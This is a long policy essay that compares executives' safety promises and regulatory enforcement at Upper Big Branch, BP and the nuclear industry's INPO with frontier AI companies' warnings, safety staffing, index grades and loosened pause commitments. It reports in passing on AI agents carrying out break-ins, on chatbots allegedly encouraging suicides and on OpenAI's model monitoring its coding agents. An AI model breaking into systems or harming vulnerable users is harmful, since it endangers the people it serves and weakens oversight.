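BP's promises constrained it more when others could enforce them. After Texas City, BP agreed with OSHA to fix specific hazards, and it paid a large settlement when the agency found that it had not fixed them all. Massey's statement to shareholders that it did not condone violations was much vaguer, and prosecutors tried and failed to hold Blankenship accountable for it.

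Christensen and his co-authors argue mainly from theory, and they do not claim that aspirational talk always leads to action. That seems to depend on how specific the promise is and on who can punish the speaker for breaking it. OceanGate, for example, dismissed the employee best placed to punish a broken promise.

### What disasters cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from companies that had a disaster. Investigators then looked for a gap between what executives said and what the company did, and usually found one. That does not show that the gap caused the disaster, because companies that never had a disaster may have the same gap.

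Suppose 1,000 plants have ten disasters in a decade, and investigators find a gap at nine of the ten. The significance of that finding depends on how many of the 1,000 plants have a gap, which nobody has counted.

| Plants with a gap | Disaster rate with a gap | Disaster rate without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 in 300 (3%) | 1 in 700 (0.14%) | 21 |
| 800 | 9 in 800 (1.1%) | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 2.25 |
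| 900 | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) | 1 |

A gap between what executives say about safety and what they do is a strong warning sign if 300 plants have one, but it doesn't help identify which plants are in danger if 900 do. Investigators would have written the same ten reports in either case. Gaps may well be common, since the Baker panel found serious faults at all five of BP's American refineries, although only one had exploded.

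Hindsight adds to the problem. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought the ending had been more predictable than did people who didn't know it. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a tower overflowed will find the warnings more striking than did a manager who received them among hundreds of others. Success distorts judgement too. Authors write about O'Neill because Alcoa's injuries fell, and seldom about chief executives who demanded prompt injury reports and saw little change.

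Evidence from before an accident is less affected by hindsight. Blankenship made his recordings in 2009, and the Telos consultants described the fear of catastrophe at Texas City two months before the explosion. But after an accident, investigators still choose which of many thousands of documents to quote. The surveys of ordinary companies don't pick companies because they had a disaster, but they mostly measure minor harm to individuals.

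A better study would choose refineries or mines at random, compare what their executives say with what they fund and reward, and count leaks, failed valve tests and overdue repairs over several years. Unlike explosions, these problems are common enough to analyse. But the researchers would need the companies' internal records, which the companies may refuse to share, as the hospitals in Tucker and Singer's experiment did.

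## Rules and inspections that do not rely on executive belief

American mines must admit federal inspectors at any time. The law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and cite every violation they see. This system could work even if a chief executive does not care about safety, or cares but misunderstands the hazard. It failed at Upper Big Branch, even though inspectors spent 1,854 hours there in 2009, about twice as many as in 2007.

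### Why 515 citations did not stop the mine

Three weeks after the explosion, Joseph Main, the head of the federal mine safety agency (MSHA), told a Senate committee that the mine had received 515 citations and orders in 2009 (*Statement of Joseph A. Main*, 2010), slightly fewer than the 549 violations in the later criminal case against Blankenship. The 515 included 48 orders to withdraw miners from an area because of repeated serious violations that Massey knew or should have known about. The mine's rate for such violations was nearly 19 times the national rate.

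A withdrawal order stopped production only until Massey fixed the hazard. The fines were small: according to an internal review by MSHA (2012), the agency proposed about $1.3 million for 684 violations in the 18 months before the explosion, or roughly $1,900 each. The president of the United Mine Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that Massey didn't have to pay until an order became final, and that it had paid very little. Massey contested 78% of the $13.5 million in penalties it received across all its mines in 2009.

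Congress increased penalties for mine safety violations in 2006, after a series of mine disasters. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA*, operators responded by contesting 27% of cases in 2009, up from 6% in 2005, and most of the challenges disputed how severe a violation was, not whether it had occurred.

MSHA also had a stronger power, which Congress intended for companies that repeatedly broke the rules. Once the agency placed a mine in "pattern of violations" status, inspectors could order miners out over every serious violation they found. But MSHA counted only final violations toward this status, and contested citations took more than 600 days on average to become final because the appeals commission had a backlog of over 16,000 cases. McAteer and colleagues report that Massey's vice-president for safety once took a violation from an inspector and told her staff, "Don't worry, we'll litigate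 it away." Massey's Upper Big Branch mine contested 77% of its serious violations between 2007 and 2009.

A mine that received a warning about pattern status had 90 days to cut its serious violations by 30% or bring them below the industry average. Upper Big Branch received a warning in December 2007 and met the target, but its violations rose sharply again in 2009. It could have received a second warning that October, but an error in the agency's screening program left it off the list.

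The error probably made little difference. Main pointed out that the mine's serious violations fell by nearly 65% in the last three months of 2009, so it would have met the improvement target anyway. Yet inspectors issued another 124 citations and orders in 2010, close to the previous year's pace, before a coal dust explosion killed 29 people on 5 April. A mine could therefore meet the target while still containing dangerous amounts of coal dust.

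Main said that MSHA had put only one mine in pattern status since Congress created the power in 1977, and that the order lapsed when the operator got one of the violations thrown out. The agency could also have asked a federal court for an injunction without waiting for appeals to finish, but Main believed no administration had tried.

### What the inspectors missed

MSHA's internal reviewers, who came from outside the district responsible for the mine, found that the agency's inspectors were dedicated but inexperienced. The lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had worked there for 13 to 52 months. During the last regular inspection before the explosion, they did not inspect areas that the blast later travelled through. Inspectors also entered the tunnel with the missing row of roof supports four times, and none cited Massey for it.

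The district used some of its powers heavily but neglected others. It did not send headquarters eight violations that met the criteria for review as "flagrant", a category that carried fines of up to $220,000. Because it lacked staff, it also skipped six investigations into whether individual managers had knowingly broken the rules. In 2004, MSHA's engineers had recommended precautions against gas from the mine floor, but by 2009 the officials who knew about this had changed jobs, and the district's ventilation files did not contain the engineers' reports.

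Massey made inspections harder by warning foremen underground when inspectors were coming, which gave the foremen time to correct violations. A long-serving MSHA official told McAteer's panel that "Massey trains our inspectors better than we do", meaning that the way the company treated inspectors affected how strictly they enforced the law.

The reviewers found no evidence that MSHA's failings had caused the explosion, a conclusion that favored the agency. Their detailed findings are easier to trust because MSHA published them even though they were embarrassing to it.

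After the explosion, MSHA began sending teams of experienced inspectors to mines with poor records, in a way that gave operators less chance to hide violations. By the end of 2011, it had made 387 of these visits and found almost 7,700 violations, about 20 per visit. In April 2011 it also placed two mines in pattern status.

### Putting safety records in front of investors

Congress also tried to use investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out, the owner must tell investors within four business days. MSHA already published all this information on its website, usually within a day, but separately for each mine, and few people visited the site.

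Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, tested whether repeating public information in this way made mines safer. They compared mines owned by the 151 firms subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Because the two groups could have differed from the start, they compared the change in each. For example, if citations had fallen by 20% in the first group and 9% in the second, they would have attributed the 11-point difference to the rule.

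Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the other mines. Coal mines covered by the rule also produced less per hour worked, which added labour costs equal to about 0.9% of revenue.

Public anger over Upper Big Branch might have affected companies with shareholders more than private ones, even without a new rule. Christensen and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule, and had responded alike to the 2006 mine safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but covered every mine. Mines report their own injuries, and Upper Big Branch had left many out. But the rule did not make companies tell investors about non-fatal injuries, so it gave them little new reason to hide any.

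When companies reported an imminent danger order, their share prices fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. For a company worth $1 billion, that fall would cost shareholders $4.1 million, far more than a typical fine. However, Upper Big Branch received only five imminent danger orders between 2000 and the explosion. Most of its violations would have appeared only in the periodic reports, alongside those of Massey's other mines. Three of those mines had more citations than Upper Big Branch in 2009.

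### Grading nuclear plants before other chief executives

American nuclear utilities created a stricter system for themselves when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island earlier that year. Another accident at the worst-run plant could have ruined them all, so their motive did not depend on any one executive's conscience. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

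In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it had studied as a possible model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third worked at other companies' plants and joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks analysing the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO could borrow experienced inspectors from the industry and match industry salaries, while the Mine Safety and Health Administration struggled to find experienced inspectors.

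INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president gathered the heads of all the utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

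Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against on-site damage and charged lower premiums for plants with the best grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 onwards, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. These concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

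The system still works in much the same way. INPO has 22 member companies and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It still grades plants from 1 to 5, and the insurer now receives copies of its reports. If a chief executive does not respond to its concerns, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend the company's membership. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

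American nuclear plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator belongs to it, so there is no comparison group, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also credits the utilities' own culture and a strong regulator. INPO keeps its grades confidential to encourage staff to speak frankly, so outsiders cannot check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

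### Why the oil industry's version was weaker

After Deepwater Horizon, the National Commission recommended that oil companies create a similar body. In December 2010 the commission's staff said that a lobbying group such as the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run it, Insurance Journal reported. Some commissioners wanted to make membership a condition of drilling in risky areas. The government could have required this because it owns the offshore oil and sets the terms for drilling.

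The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry set up in 2011, was affiliated with API, according to the National Academies, and membership was voluntary. In 2016 the National Academies were still calling for an independent organisation with compulsory membership and no role in lobbying, WorkBoat reported. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), the centre's director, Charlie Williams, replied that "we'd love for everybody to be a member" and that non-members could also use its tools. This arrangement may spread good practice among companies that want it, but the companies that most need an audit can choose not to join.

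Joint action on safety was harder for the oil industry than for the nuclear industry. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drilling rigs move between wells and use technology that companies want to hide from competitors. Oil executives also worried that working together on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. But the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so fragmentation alone does not explain the difference. Oil companies also had no shared insurer that could make it expensive to leave a joint safety program.

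The National Academies found considerable but uneven progress in managing the risk of major offshore accidents, with critical gaps remaining, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023). This progress cannot be credited to the centre alone, because the government and individual companies also changed their practices after 2010.

### Access, penalties and the power to stop work

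To work on an unwilling executive, outside pressure needs inspectors who can see the hazard, a penalty larger than the gain from ignoring it, and someone with the power to stop the work. The mine agency, the disclosure rule and INPO combined these in different ways.

| | Access to the hazard | Cost of a bad result | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSHA at Upper Big Branch | Frequent, but foremen had warning | About $1,900 per violation, often contested | Until the company fixed each hazard |
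| Disclosure rule | Depends on MSHA's inspectors | A lower share price | None |
| INPO | Two weeks on site, with experts from other plants | Higher premiums, embarrassment before peers | Mainly through the NRC |

How well a fine deters violations depends on inspectors' access, because a company discounts the fine by the chance that nobody will notice. If a manager saves $5,000 by sending the dusting crew to do other work, and inspectors catch this half the time, the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to outweigh the savings. The expected cost of an average fine at Upper Big Branch would be $950, even if the company paid promptly.

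Stopping work costs a company more than most fines, and it hurts most where managers put production first. Companies also lose that money when inspectors are wrong, so they need a way to appeal. Their incentive to settle then depends on who bears the cost of delay. Massey kept mining while its appeals were pending, so it gained from a slow process. Peach Bottom's reactors stood idle until the regulator accepted a restart plan, so its owner had a strong reason to settle the dispute.

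Correcting an executive who is mistaken about safety takes less pressure than moving one who is indifferent to it. If John Browne had heard a poor grade for Texas City read out in front of his competitors, he would have known about it whatever the summaries he received left out. An indifferent executive might have ignored the grade but would still have noticed the insurance bill. INPO's combination of grades and insurance costs is useful because outsiders seldom know whether an executive is mistaken or indifferent.

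### When rules produce paperwork

A common objection to heavy regulation is that companies learn to satisfy the paperwork requirements without reducing the hazard. Upper Big Branch offers some support for this. In the 18 months before the explosion, Massey submitted 75 changes to the mine's ventilation plan, and MSHA's reviewers thought the company's engineers were relying on the agency's specialists to find the faults. "They're trying to use duct tape to fix things instead of engineering," said Richard Kline, an assistant district manager at MSHA. The agency itself had more directives than an employee could reasonably learn.

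INPO tries to avoid this by judging how well a plant works instead of whether it complies with each rule, and it does not write its reports as checklists. Some governments instead require a safety case, an approach a British inquiry endorsed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to present evidence that its particular installation is safe in its operating conditions, which makes it harder to copy a general rule and claim to have followed it.

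A safety case is still a document, and a regulator must be able to tell a good one from a bad one. To use the approach widely, the American offshore regulator would need much more technical expertise and inspections lasting several days, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023). Its inspections currently take a day or less.

The objection is also weaker for simple rules about physical conditions. At the mines Christensen and colleagues studied, injuries fell along with citations, so better compliance there seems to have involved more than paperwork. The rock dust rule at Upper Big Branch required enough limestone, not an elaborate plan, and a dust test could show whether a tunnel complied. But inspectors had to post their samples to a laboratory and wait two or three weeks for the results, by which time the miners had moved on. Government researchers had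 spent more than 20 years developing a meter that gave results underground immediately, but MSHA had never required mines to use one.

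## What AI company leaders say about risk, and what they spend on it

Mining and oil executives mostly assured people that their operations were safe, as Don Blankenship did in his Senate testimony. Several leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, say instead that the technology could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

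### Warnings from 2014 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the leaders' public statements up to November 2025. Altman's statements changed the most. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he urged senators to license AI developers and require outside audits. By 2025 he expected the transition to much smarter AI to feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

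Altman sounded more worried again in 2026. In September he described two ways AI progress "could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). They were losing control of AI and concentrating too much power (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). On 30 November he called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, can outstrip human abilities. But he also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

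Amodei has been more consistent. In July 2023 he warned Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. In January 2026 he published an essay on AI's dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found that it mostly repeated earlier concerns, sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared current models to aircraft and said future ones might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". He wants governments to be able to block a model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

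Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body to vet models before release. It would resemble FINRA, the body through which Wall Street's brokers regulate themselves.

But Hassabis, Google's best-known voice on AI risk, no longer runs Google DeepMind. In August 2026 he became its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main AI models, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told an AI summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

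Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now SpaceXAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%, and in November 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, not humans. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has sounded the least alarmed. In a 2024 interview he classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it saw at the time. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI.

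### Why a warning is not a commitment

Warning of a hazard does not commit the speaker to doing anything about it. An executive could sign the extinction statement and spend nothing on safety without breaking his word. The statement is even vaguer than Massey's claim that the company did not condone violations, because it does not specify who should make the risk a priority.

The leaders also tend to warn about the technology in general, or about models that do not exist yet. When they discuss their own companies, they tend to stress their commitment to safety, as John Browne did at BP. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that it was "deeply committed to safety". The second statement is an espoused commitment, which outsiders can check against the company's budgets, schedules, pay, reporting and lines of authority.

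Browne could point to falling injury rates, but an AI executive who has publicly described how his product might kill millions of people cannot later say he was thinking of minor accidents. He might still misjudge how close the danger is, as Stockton Rush did with the Titan. If he doesn't, a gap between his words and his company's conduct would have to mean that he was insincere or that the company lacked mechanisms for acting on what he said.

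Some observers suspect a commercial motive. Kahn thought Amodei's January essay worked partly as "a novella-length marketing message", because Anthropic's safety measures also make its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want. He added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies wanted public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules.

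Amodei's request for a regulator that could block Anthropic's own models is better evidence of commitment than a warning, because the regulator could cost the company money. But it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would sacrifice less than if it promised to act alone.

### How AI differs from mines and refineries

Oil companies can learn from a long record of disasters. Their engineers know how a corroded pipe or an untested valve leads to an explosion, so they can count and fix such faults. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale the leaders describe, so nobody knows which small failures would come before one. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quoted Hassabis on recent break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He called the break-ins "early warning shots" and said they were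 not that major because the systems were not yet that powerful.

Those break-ins may be near misses, like the gas that entered a North Sea well four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. They may also be more like cut hands at a refinery, which are easy to count but reveal little about the main danger. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report safety scores, raise the same doubt. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, said that passing benchmarks showed only "basic functionality".

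Most of the harm from AI also falls on people outside the company. AI researchers work in offices, unlike Dean Jones and Brian Collins, who worked in the bad air they complained about at Upper Big Branch. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. When an interviewer asked Amodei whether Anthropic's model had played a part in an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used it. A chief executive in his position needs information from customers as well as employees.

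This difference is one of degree, since the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people who lived near the plant. Human extinction would also kill AI companies' staff and executives, but sharing his passengers' risk did not make Rush careful.

AI researchers can leave their jobs much more easily than Massey's miners could under their employment agreements. Nolan reported that Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Other researchers have left and publicly warned about AI's dangers. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) described one such case in September, shortly after Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, gave a similar warning.

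A company that depends on scarce researchers has a strong reason to listen to them. But a worried researcher who resigns can no longer object in meetings or see test results. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may agree with management more than the original staff did.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to give the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test large models, so the promise resembled a protected budget.

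The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then, the team would get 20. If the company tripled its total every year, it would have 2,700 units three years later, and the team's 20 would be less than 1% of the total. OpenAI also did not say how quickly the team would receive its share.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

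Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%. OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of the computing power in later years, but it dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period.

OpenAI's promise named an amount and a team, which Massey's S-1 programme never did for rock dusting, but it included no means of enforcement. Leike could request chips but not allocate them. Nobody outside the company could check the accounts or impose a fine, as OSHA could with BP. Leike's main remaining option was to resign, which he did, and he joined Anthropic the same month.

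OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its other research groups and put John Schulman, another co-founder, in charge of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI described several safety research teams under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and listed eight subteams and projects, including tests for dangerous abilities and research on automating alignment work. Spreading safety research across a company can bring it closer to the models people use, but makes it harder to see how much of this research the company is doing.

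### What companies disclose about staff and spending

In a survey sent in April 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to name their technical safety research teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Four companies, including xAI, did not return the survey. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

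Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a staffing figure, "10+". It described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. The institute had asked companies to distinguish this work from longer-term research, so the one staffing figure it received gives little indication of how many people study the catastrophic risks the leaders warn about.

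The survey did not ask what share of computing power or spending went to safety. The sums that companies and their leaders have announced are mostly gifts and grants:

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI | $25 billion in total, at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026 | Curing disease, and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research |
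| OpenAI grants | $2 million | Outside research on AI and mental health |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their wealth | Philanthropy in general |
| Anthropic's employees | Billions of dollars in shares, which the company is matching | Charities |

None of these figures shows how much a company spends on making its own models safe. The OpenAI Foundation did not say how it would divide the first $1 billion between health and AI resilience. The Anthropic pledges, which Kahn took from Amodei's January essay, are some evidence of what the founders want from their wealth but do not require them to spend any of it on safety.

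OpenAI's survey answers contain better evidence, though they don't give a cost. The company said one of its most capable models, at its highest reasoning setting, reviews the work of its internal coding agents and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or break security rules. This monitoring uses computing power that OpenAI could otherwise sell or use for research, so it is an enacted commitment, although it also protects the company's own systems.

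*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that total AI spending will exceed $7 trillion over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. One percent of that annual figure would be $14 billion. No published figures show whether AI companies together spend close to that much on safety.

### Why safety shares are hard to compare

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are technical staff. Of the technical staff, 60 study how to control future models, 140 build safeguards for current products, and 100 protect the company from hackers. The company could count only the 60 and truthfully say that 1.5% of its employees work on safety, or count all 300 and say that 30% of its technical staff do. Two companies that choose different definitions could report very different shares while doing the same work.

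Some work serves both safety and commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Stopping thieves from copying a model prevents misuse and protects the company's most valuable property. An accountant could reasonably count all of the cost of such work as safety spending, or none of it.

Even a reliable total for safety spending could mislead, as maintenance spending did at Texas City. An AI company could expand its safety budget by hiring people to filter offensive content, while leaving the team that studies loss of control short of computing power. One company's figures over several years, under a fixed definition, would be more informative than a comparison between companies. It would also help to know how often managers refuse safety researchers' requests for computing power, since they reportedly refused such requests from Leike's team.

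Outsiders know more about BP's training budget in 2004 than about any frontier AI company's safety budget today. They know about BP's budget because the company gave investigators its documents after 15 people died.

### Shares and planned stock market listings

Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. They face pressure to justify those valuations by continuing to release better models.

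Owning shares gives executives and staff more reason to consider long-term risk than an annual bonus does, because a disaster in ten years would still hurt anyone who had kept their shares. A stock market listing weakens this incentive by making the shares easier to sell. An employee who has sold her shares loses no money on them if a model released while she worked there later causes a disaster.

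Even owners who never sell have too little at stake, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and everyone else would bear the rest. A founder who has pledged 80% of his wealth to charity has less to gain personally from a higher share price, but he may want a high price even more if he thinks the charities will do good with the money.

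Caskey and Ozel found a link between earnings forecasts and workplace injuries, which is another reason to worry about OpenAI and Anthropic listing on the stock market. Injuries also fell after private equity firms took companies off the market, the reverse of what the two AI companies would be doing. Warehouse injuries are very different from an AI catastrophe, but in both cases someone has to decide whether to accept a delay that investors will notice. Jeff Dean, who left Google in 2026 to start a research company, said that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan.

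American listed companies have to explain how they pay their top executives, which is how the bonus formulas at Massey, Transocean and Boeing became public. Once OpenAI and Anthropic are listed, shareholders and journalists could see whether their chief executives lose pay when the company misses a safety goal.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, news reports and the survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, using an absolute standard rather than comparing it with its rivals, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

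| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

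The institute uses an American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, although one passage of the Index gives it a C+. Of the four companies not in the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Existential safety, the domain closest to the leaders' warnings, covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this domain. It makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, the same share as information sharing, so a company can offset a poor plan for controlling its models by publishing good documentation.

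Safety frameworks are the companies' published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find any. The reviewers criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The four highest-scoring companies had also weakened earlier promises to pause development.

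### Does rhetoric outpace behaviour?

One of the Index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public messages with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". OpenAI had opposed a California AI safety law and changed its position on an Illinois one within a month. Reviewers criticised its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Musk had personally supported an earlier California safety bill, but xAI was silent on most policy questions.

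Most of the examples are of companies lobbying against rules that their leaders' warnings might seem to support, but an executive can fear a catastrophe and still think a particular bill is badly written. The examples do not show that the companies neglect safety internally. The reviewers would have needed figures on staff and computing power to establish that, and most companies withheld them.

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also accepts that relying on documents may undervalue safety culture. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so missing answers could explain some of the drop. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

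The institute also has opinions about what AI companies should do. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two indicators probably have little effect on the overall grades. Both belong to information sharing, which has ten indicators, so if the reviewers weighted them equally, the two would make up about 3% of a company's result. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and the company still received an F for existential safety.

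Unlike INPO's inspectors at nuclear plants, the Index's reviewers had to work from documents, so a better informed panel might grade some companies higher and others lower. No insurer or regulator has to act on an F from the Index.

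## AI release schedules and promises to slow down

AI companies keep most of their safety spending private, but their release dates are public. Those dates are therefore one of the few ways outsiders can compare what an executive says about safety with what the company does. Testing a model takes weeks, and fixing the problems it reveals can take longer. A company that finds a problem just before a planned release may feel pressure from a rival's next model, much as a factory supervisor who finds a fault may feel pressure from the plant manager to keep the line running.

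### From firm promises to conditional ones

The first safety frameworks included promises to halt development if the risks became too high. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. That December OpenAI began to rate its models' risks from low to critical. It would release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

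By February 2026 these four companies had made their promises depend partly on what others did. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that adopting them would protect society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Meta promised the same month to stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk, but counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched a dangerous one already on the market would not qualify. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival.

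In February 2026, Anthropic retreated furthest from its promises because it had promised the most. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy warned that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was the front-runner and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

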